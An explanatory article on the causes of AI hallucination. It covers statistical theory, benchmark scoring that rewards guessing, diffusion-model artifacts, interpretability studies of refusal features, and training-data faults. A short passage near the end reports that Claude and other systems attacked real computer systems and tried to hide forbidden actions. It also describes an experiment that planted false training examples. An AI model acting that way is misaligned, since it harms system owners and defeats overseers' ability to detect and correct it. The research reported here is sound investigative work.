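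A second theorem estimates how common these errors should be for arbitrary facts, those that follow no pattern. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call this share, 20%, the singleton rate. Removing a random mention would have a 20% chance of removing all record of that person's birthday from the data. The singleton rate therefore also estimates the chance that a new mention concerns someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this method, which statisticians use to estimate the total probability of everything missing from a sample.

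If users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, roughly 20% of their questions concern someone new to the model. A guess will be right for one in 365 of those, so a calibrated model that always answers should be wrong about 20% of the time. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E꜀| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and min|E꜀| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays that number is 364, so the second term takes off only about half a percentage point. The third term allows for chance, and at N = 1,000 it comes to about 2.4, or 240 percentage points. The formal guarantee is therefore empty for an example this small. With 100 million mentions and the same singleton rate, the allowance shrinks to 1.5 points and the bound is about 18%.

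A model with a perfect memory would answer correctly for all 200 people mentioned once. Its errors would fall on people absent from the data, and the singletons only indicate how often questions about such people will come up. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If the data covered 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the rest five times each, there would be 4,200 mentions and the rate would be below 5%.

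Kalai and colleagues also show that a learner that memorises every answer it has seen, and spreads its guesses evenly over the rest, is calibrated and has an error rate of at most about the singleton rate, plus an allowance for chance. For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that any calibrated method can achieve.

The theory fits the observation that models seldom get a country's capital wrong, since text repeats capitals constantly. It fits book and article references less well, because chatbots often invent them even though real publications tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Something similar may apply to the invented precedents in court filings, since later judgments repeat the names of important cases.

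The earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes an error that does not come from missing information. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. So an investigator who finds a wrong count should ask the model to spell the word before concluding that the fact was unlearnable.

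*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) provides experimental support for the link with rare facts. Miao and Kearns trained very simple language models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements among the outputs rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then repeated a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5%, to make the models overconfident about facts they had seen. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, with statistically significant reductions in six of eight configurations. Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory, reviewed the paper, but the experiment is still a proper intervention on the training data. Its models and facts were much simpler than those behind a chatbot.

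The assumption that facts are arbitrary also matters. An earlier version of the bound (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this leaves almost no room for a model to discover anything. In science, some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against data from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training on more facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries.

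If each promising candidate has probability q of being true, their theory gives q/(1 − q) discoveries for every hallucination among the candidates. That is one discovery per hallucination at q = 50%, and one for every four at q = 20%. Removing rare facts from the training data might therefore make a model more reliable but less inventive. Valkenaar's birthplace is also between the extremes, because always answering "Amsterdam" would be right for 22% of such botanists, far more often than choosing among the possible birthplaces with equal probability.

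### Why scoring rewards guessing

The theorems describe models after pretraining. Later training largely teaches models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guesses to how developers and outsiders score models.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, answering "Amsterdam" earns 0.22 points on average. Any answer that could be right scores higher on average than abstaining.

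A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an error cost L points and an abstention earn 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 0 with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1 point, 75% with 3 points and 90% with 9 points. For "Amsterdam", a penalty of 0.3 points would be enough to make abstaining the better choice.

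Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Even there, an answer that fails to help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

To see how scoring affects the choice of a system, they tested four leading models in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did not, the system replied "I don't know". The table gives the results as percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

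| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | No answer with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

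Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which means stating the scoring rule in the question. They repeated the test with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error, and the safeguard then improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1 point, Gemini's average score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Without the safeguard, all four models were badly overconfident even when told the penalty. At 3 and 9 points they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

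Abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, so the researchers replaced the safeguard there with one that picks the better of two answers. The result shows that a second attempt can help, but not that accuracy scoring would favour the original safeguard.

Their figures for two smaller OpenAI models show most clearly that guessing adds far more errors than correct answers. In the ordinary test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini was told to make its best guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 points to 21.8%, and its error rate rose by 55.9 points to 76.7%.

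This last comparison changed only the stated rule, and the effect was very large. This is good evidence that much of a model's guessing depends on what the instructions ask for. There is weaker support for the historical claim that leaderboards caused developers to build models that guess. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini abstained often, even though their developers faced the same leaderboards as everyone else. The incentive is real, but companies evidently respond to it differently.

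### Hallucination rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, reports wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answers nearly every question correctly but never abstains therefore has a rate of 100%, while a model that answers few correctly can have a rate near zero if it abstains on almost all the others.

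The website Live in the Future lists rates from spring 2026 of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have come out since. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of all questions, which leaves about 6% for abstentions and partial answers. GPT-5.5 therefore gave about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. The website puts this figure at 1.5 because it divides 86 by 57.

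For the other two models the website gives only an approximate accuracy, also about 57%. If that is right, Claude Opus 4.7 answered about 15% of all questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on 28%, while for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both figures were about 21%. A ranking by accuracy would then not separate three models that differ greatly in how often they mislead a user.

Converting the SimpleQA results to the same measure gives about 97% for Gemini 3 Pro, 92% for Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. The questions are different, so these numbers don't establish a trend. The models' ranking depends heavily on the measure, since Gemini 3 Pro has the worst rate here but made the fewest errors.

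### Images between the modes

A similar argument applies to the training of image generators, although they do not abstain and are not scored on tests that reward guessing. A network can fit its training images well and still produce things that none of them contain.

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) starts with data much simpler than images. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 50,000 single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each cluster, or mode. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it almost never occurs in such data. When the model generated 100 million new numbers, however, some fell in the gaps between modes. The researchers call this mode interpolation.

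The cause is how the network estimates noise. When little noise remains, a number just below 1.5 almost certainly started near 1, and one just above it near 2. The correct estimate of the clean value therefore jumps at 1.5. A neural network learns a smooth slope instead of the jump, and a number that reaches the slope can get stuck between 1 and 2.

The researchers tested this explanation. They knew the true distribution, so they could calculate the correct score function, which gives the direction in which probability rises fastest and is equivalent to the correct noise estimate. When they used it in place of the network's version and changed nothing else, the false values disappeared. More training data and more denoising steps made them rarer. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 reduced the number of false values between it and its neighbour.

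In a second experiment, each training picture had three columns. The first could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did. The model wasn't averaging pixels. Aithal and colleagues found that the pictures with two squares lay between two groups of ordinary pictures in the network's internal representation.

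They also trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands, and it generated some hands with six to eight fingers. Extra fingers therefore don't appear only because hands in ordinary photographs are small or partly hidden. But the result is weaker evidence for mode interpolation, because nobody knows the correct score function for photographs of hands and the researchers could not repeat the decisive test.

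The same work also provides a way to detect errors. During the late denoising steps, the model's estimate of the finished picture settles for a normal output but keeps changing for one that falls in a gap. Applying a cutoff to this variation produced the following results.

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Normal outputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Points on a grid | 96% | 95% |
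| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The hand figures come from about 130 images that the researchers labelled themselves. The filter discards a fifth of the good images, which would be wasteful in practice, but its results show that some information about the error is available during generation.

Two papers from 2026 develop the explanation. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* compares two common ways of running a diffusion model. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step, while DDIM does not. Near the midpoint between two modes, a DDIM sample can get stuck where fresh noise would push a DDPM sample out. So the sampling procedure can be part of the cause, even when the trained network is the same. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* proves that an overly smooth score function assigns probability to regions without real data, and presents a way to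 make the learned function steeper. The method reduced but did not eliminate hallucinations in tests on synthetic and real data. Measuring hallucinations reliably in natural images remains an open problem.

### Extra limbs and local patches

A model with a perfect score function for its training set would have the opposite fault, because it could only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, and found that two properties of these networks are enough to prevent this in practice. Each pixel's update depends only on nearby pixels (locality), and the same rule applies everywhere in the picture (equivariance).

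Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible score function under these limits. It pulls each small patch of the noisy picture towards similar patches from the training images. These patches may come from different images and positions, so the result is a mosaic of training patches that fit their neighbours. Given only one all-black and one all-white training image, and patches of three by three pixels, the formula generates a vast number of new black-and-white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

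The theory predicts the individual images that trained networks produce. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, then compared the results pixel by pixel. On four sets of small images (digits, clothes, objects and faces), the median r² was about 0.9 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. They fitted only the patch size at each stage to the networks.

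Patch size also explains extra limbs. Patches start large and shrink to less than about five pixels in the late stages. Parts of a garment further apart than this develop independently, so each can become a trouser leg regardless of how many legs there already are. On pictures of clothes, the networks produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same faults from the same noise. For these small models, an investigator can therefore explain a particular extra leg and find the training patches it resembles. The investigator could also test the explanation by enlarging the late patches in the formula and checking whether the leg disappears.

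Most current image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. The unchanged formula matched the outputs of one such network with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only reproduces training images. The networks with attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a more coherent object. Local patches therefore explain part of what these generators do, and the role of attention has not been fully explained. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models that work with discrete symbols, but also leaves attention-based models to future work.

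A sixth finger in a generated image could result from smoothness, through mode interpolation, or from locality, and both could contribute in the same generator. If mode interpolation is the cause, more training images of hands and more denoising steps should make extra fingers rarer. If locality is the cause, they should persist until distant parts of the hand can affect each other late in denoising.

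### From rates to single answers

Some researchers have concluded from results like these that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this holds only for pretrained models. A system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" would be easy to build and would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that deciding when to abstain can take less ability than answering correctly. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

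The reply is correct, but the example avoids errors by being of little use. Kalai and colleagues cite work by other theorists showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The two positions are compatible. Abstention can remove false answers, but it also leaves unanswered some questions the model would have answered correctly. In the SimpleQA test, the safeguard lowered Gemini's accuracy by ten points and its error rate by nineteen.

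A more basic limit for diagnosis is that the theory of language models concerns error rates rather than individual errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the real date is in the autumn. Under the theory, the question is risky because few texts give the birthday of a computer scientist. But the theory doesn't explain why the model gave 3 July rather than another wrong date, or why it answered despite the instruction.

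The theorems do not strictly apply to this chatbot either, because they bound the errors of calibrated models, and training after pretraining can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A finished model may therefore make more or fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests.

The scoring argument offers a way to test a single false answer. An investigator can repeat the question many times with no stated penalty, then with a stated penalty of 9 points for an error. In the SimpleQA study, models nearly always abstained more as the penalty rose. If the model mostly switches from the false answer to "I don't know", the answer was probably a guess that it could have withheld. If the model keeps giving the false answer, the result is harder to interpret, because the same models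 were overconfident at high penalties. The answer could come from a widely repeated mistake in the training text, or from a failure of whatever process normally leads the model to abstain.

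## The view that a mechanism inside the model fails

When a chatbot declines one question and answers the next with an invented fact, the computations behind the two replies must differ. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) locates part of this difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It identifies features that lead the model to decline, and others that suppress those features when a name is familiar. In one false answer, a familiar name had suppressed the features for declining even though the model couldn't supply the fact.

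This view is compatible with the statistical one, and Lindsey and colleagues also trace the tendency to guess back to pretraining. But they add a claim about what happens inside the model on a particular prompt, and researchers can test that claim by changing the model's activations.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

A transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, for example from "Michael" to "Jordan". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers then use neurons to process the information at each position. Both add their results to the residual stream.

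Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features in place of neurons. The training penalised it for inaccurate imitation and for using many features at once. It had 30 million features. The researchers labelled a feature by reading passages of text in which it was active and looking for what the passages had in common.

For a given prompt, they then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. Its imitation is never exact, so they add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the real model. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that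 promotes the word "Austin". It adds 2 to that feature's input, and the attribution graph shows an arrow of strength 2 between them. A negative connection gives an inhibiting arrow.

The full graph is far too large to read, so a pruning step removes the features and arrows that contribute little to the output. The researchers then manually group the remaining features that have similar meanings and roles. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote "Austin". Another path leads more directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

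The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it in Claude itself, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento".

Because the method holds attention fixed, its graphs cannot explain why the model moved information from one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, so readers cannot use them to judge how often the method would explain a hallucination picked at random.

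### Batkin, Jordan and Karpathy

Claude 3.5 Haiku has no information about the name Michael Batkin. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". When they used the chat format to ask which sport he plays, it apologised and replied that it could not find a record of such a person.

The graph for the apology contains two competing paths. In one, features related to sport promote the names of sports. In the other, which was stronger on this prompt, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that fire in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. A group of "unknown name" features, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, further strengthens the "can't answer" group.

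For Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, so the sports path determines the output.

The researchers then examined an error that the model made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It declined to name a paper by Joshua Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. No "known answer" features were active for Batson.

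The proposed cause is therefore that the model had enough information about Karpathy to activate the features for a familiar name, but not enough to name one of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the features in the real model.

| Question | Normal reply | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
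| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" | Still does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | Activate "known answer" | Hallucinates, and more strongly as the activation increases |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names someone else's paper | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

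The Karpathy result matters most for diagnosis because the researchers changed the suspected cause of a natural hallucination and the hallucination went away. But it took a large change. To suppress a feature, they usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which ordinary prompts may never produce. The result shows that these features can determine whether the model answers, but it is weaker evidence about how much they contributed at their normal, rather low level.

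Activating the "unknown name" features had no effect on the Jordan question, although it should have had some if these features were a strong cause of declining. Perhaps the features for Jordan continued to suppress the refusal, or perhaps the graph lacks an important part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues conclude from this result, and from how strong their interventions generally had to be, that they have found only part of the mechanism. However, they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which prevented them from adjusting their account to fit the results.

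A diagnosis of the Karpathy answer has to explain why the model answered at all and why it chose that paper. The experiments address only why it answered. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model chose the paper as a plausible guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is among the best known in that field. This is very likely right, but an investigator could check by suppressing the deep learning features and seeing whether the title changes.

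People without access to the weights can also test this explanation. If a familiar name turns off the refusal, replacing "Andrej Karpathy" with an invented name should make the model decline much more often, while using the name of an equally famous researcher should often produce another confident answer. This test can't identify the features involved, but a negative result would count against the explanation.

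A model can have the answer even when its "can't answer" features are active. In a short experiment in *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic instructed Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, it gave the correct simplification, 3√3. In the attribution graph, features for role-playing a child and a feature for problems that are not easy to solve both strengthened the path to "I don't know". The difficulty feature was also active when the model played a graduate student, but it still answered, so that feature alone was not enough to produce "I don't know". The model also answered as a preschooler when the number was 25. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and they concern one graph, but they are a good reason to read the system prompt before concluding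 that the model lacks a fact.

### Entity recognition in open models

The evidence from Claude comes from a handful of prompts, and the model's weights are private. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2025) had already found similar features in open-weight models, using a more systematic design.

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models to complete facts about them, such as the name of the director of *12 Angry Men*. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. A model can correctly guess facts about an entity it has no information on, so some of these labels are probably wrong.

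Ferrando and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to split the activations at the last token of each name into features, and scored every feature by how well it separated the two groups:

score = share of unknown entities on which it fires − share of known entities on which it fires

A feature that fires on 70% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 for films. They reversed the subtraction to find features for known entities. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

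The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top "unknown" feature fired on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the top "known" feature fired on the correct versions. The "unknown" features fired more often, and the "known" features less often, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

These results show a correlation. To test for a causal role, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, a kind of intervention called steering:

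new x = x + α × d

Here x is the residual stream at a given position, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. They applied the formula to the chat version of the model and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, although in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

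The steering strength was again very high. Ferrando and colleagues chose α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. If the two are perpendicular, the original activations account for only a fifth of the squared length of the result. An intervention that large could produce a refusal partly by overwhelming the other information in the residual stream, so they compared their results with steering by ten randomly chosen features at the same strength.

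Their other experiment is more persuasive because it needs no such push. They altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the direction of the "unknown" feature, and refusals dropped considerably. This suggests that the chat model uses that direction when it refuses, though removing a direction from the whole network can also disturb other processes that share it. The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

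*Does the Model Use the Feature?*, an audit published in October 2026, re-examines these two Gemma features to distinguish their effects under steering from their role in the model's normal behaviour. Steering with a feature can change a behaviour even if the feature is not part of what normally produces it. The audit counts a reply as an abstention if it gives no substantive answer, for example because it expresses uncertainty, declines, or rejects the question's premise. Ferrando and colleagues had searched the replies for a set of common refusal phrases. The broader definition is useful for heavily steered models, whose refusals may not use the usual wording.

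Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible link between the features and the recall of facts. In Gemma 2, certain attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) move facts from the position of a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and steering with the "known" feature increased it. An attribution graph of the kind built for Claude would not show this effect, because the method holds attention fixed. An investigator who relied only on the graph might therefore overlook a failure to retrieve a stored fact.

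Recognising an entity is different from having a particular fact about it, as the Karpathy case shows. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked separately for features that could predict errors on questions the model did answer. In Gemma 2B, a model from the previous generation, the best one responded to text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a news report that a patient's condition "was not disclosed". It was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with an AUROC of 73.2%. This means a randomly chosen error had a 73.2% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature helps predict errors, but it is far too unreliable to identify the cause of any single one.

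### Late and weak signals to abstain

The proposed failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku is that familiarity switches off the refusal. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure in ten newer models, in which the signals to abstain are present but come late and are often too weak.

The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. The researchers tested them on three sets of questions, which mix answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer, or whose supporting text lacks the necessary information. For each question they calculated a margin from the model's raw scores just before it generated its first token:

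margin = highest score of any token that starts an answer − highest score of any token that starts an abstention

A margin of zero or more favors answering. The margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin in this range, from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma model.

The margin is the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and MLP layers, plus a small remainder. To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them all. The gates on components that made little difference moved as pushed. The components whose gates stayed closed under pressure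 to open, or open under pressure to close, made up what they call the commit-abstain circuit. It contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of the components, with a median of 5.2%.

The components that promote answering are mostly in earlier layers. The margin in favour of answering grows through about the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ends up wrongly answering or correctly abstaining. It then drops sharply when the model abstains, but keeps rising for a while when it answers.

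Making the abstention components up to three times stronger lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying these components to 1,000 times their normal strength did not eliminate the false answers. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstention.

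Removing the components that promote answering mostly reduced abstention, whereas on the simplest version of this account it should increase it. The removal turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. (The percentages may use a different base, but the direction is clear.) This is probably because the gates pick out components that push towards an answer more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Removing them therefore takes away much of the model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, and "commitment-promoting" is a somewhat misleading name for them.

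A small classifier trained on the individual contributions decided between answering and abstaining better than the models did. Its accuracy was 81.4%, a gain of 12.2 points, and wrongful abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The contributions therefore contain information about whether a question is answerable, and the model loses some of it when it adds them together.

An investigator would look for different findings under the two accounts. If familiarity has switched off the refusal, the signals to abstain should be weak from the start and recover when the investigator suppresses the recognition features. If the signals are only late, they should be visible in the last layers but too small to reverse the margin. Both could occur in one model. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions such as "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy", so their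 results neither confirm nor refute the diagnosis of the Karpathy error.

### The layer at which an error becomes fixed

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, try to find the layer at which a single answer goes wrong. At each layer, they take the residual stream at the position where the answer will appear and pass it directly through the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for words. The few words with the highest scores become the points of a map for that layer.

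To draw an arrow from word v to word w, they find the prompt token whose activations most favour v, replace it with an unrelated token and run the model again. The strength of the arrow is the resulting drop in the probability of w:

strength(v → w) = P(w | original prompt) − P(w | prompt with that token replaced)

In one example, a prompt for the small model Qwen3-0.6B contains the word "bank", and the word "river" makes clear that a riverbank is meant. The top-ranked words relate to rivers at first but to finance in later layers, and the model gives the wrong continuation. Bhatia and colleagues track this shift with a score for how well the words fit the context. They mark the layers where a prediction first appears, where the wrong meaning overtakes the right one, and where the prediction settles on the wrong one. They hypothesize that words which often occur together in the training text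 pull the activations towards the wrong meaning.

The maps are easy to read, but an arrow from v depends only on which prompt token the researchers replace. If "river" is the main support for both "water" and "shore", those two words get identical arrows to every other word. The map then can't show which of them influenced the answer, if either did. Bhatia and colleagues say the method is "not a mechanistic decomposition of the full forward pass".

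The layer of commitment needs its own test. An investigator could insert activations from a prompt that the model interprets correctly, once just before the marked layer and once just after it. If the error becomes fixed at that layer, only the earlier insertion should correct the answer.

Bhatia and colleagues report an average faithfulness score of 0.71 for their explanations across four small models, compared with 0.59 for the next best method, causal tracing, and 0.25 for LIME. In the current version of the paper, a language model scores each explanation out of ten, mainly for identifying the word that should have settled the meaning and describing how it affected the model. The judge can find that word by reading the prompt, so an explanation could earn many of the points without describing the computation correctly. An earlier version gives the same scores but describes a different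 way of calculating them, so the comparison is hard to rely on.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) instead looks for the decision at the generation step where the model produces the answer itself. Since every step runs through all the layers, an error could have both a decisive token and a decisive layer.

### From complete maps to investigations

Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses less on mapping whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year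 earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, 2025).

Despite the change, the team still looks for internal causes. Lindsey argues that the need for forensic investigation is growing because Claude and other AI systems have behaved in seriously unwanted ways, such as attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. In these cases, investigators ask what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the context influenced its decision. Lindsey also argues for monitoring activations directly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may omit the step an investigator needs.

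## The view that the cause lies in the training data

The features that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to credit Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper formed during training, so an investigator can look for the texts that shaped them. The same network trained on different text would have answered differently, so on this view an explanation that stops at the model's activations is incomplete. The view also has practical appeal, because a developer who finds a bad document can correct it before training the next model.

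Because most companies keep their training data private, most of the evidence comes from open models and from small models that researchers trained themselves.

### Falsehoods, gaps and crowding out

The simplest data fault is a falsehood that the model learned. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 deliberately false ones. In one version the false examples gave "Na", the symbol for sodium, wherever the answer should have been silver, and in another they replaced Canada with Korea. On new questions the models repeated the planted error 78% to 87% of the time. The same models never made it after fine-tuning on clean data, which is strong evidence that the false examples caused it. But one in ten training examples contained the same mistake, a much higher proportion than a typical error on the web would make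 up.

A model can also go wrong because the truth hardly appears in its training data. Hendrika Valkenaar's birthplace is one example, and birthdays that appear only once in the training text are another. In these cases the investigator won't find a false document behind the error, because the model guessed.

In other cases the data contain the truth, but a more frequent association crowds it out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" is so strongly associated with him that the word "singer" has too little effect. To study this, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements, all of them true by construction. Pairs of statements shared most of their wording but had different endings, and one ending was between 2 and 100 times as common as the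 other. The errors followed

R = α × log(P / P꜀)

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P꜀ are fitted constants. R is the rate at which the model gives the common ending where the rare one is correct, divided by the rate at which it gives the common ending where that is correct. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much to R as going from 5:1 to 50:1. R also rose when the distinguishing word made up less of the sentence, and, more surprisingly, when the model was larger. The largest models had 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to today's chatbots.

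The three faults call for different corrections, and each correction can serve as a test.

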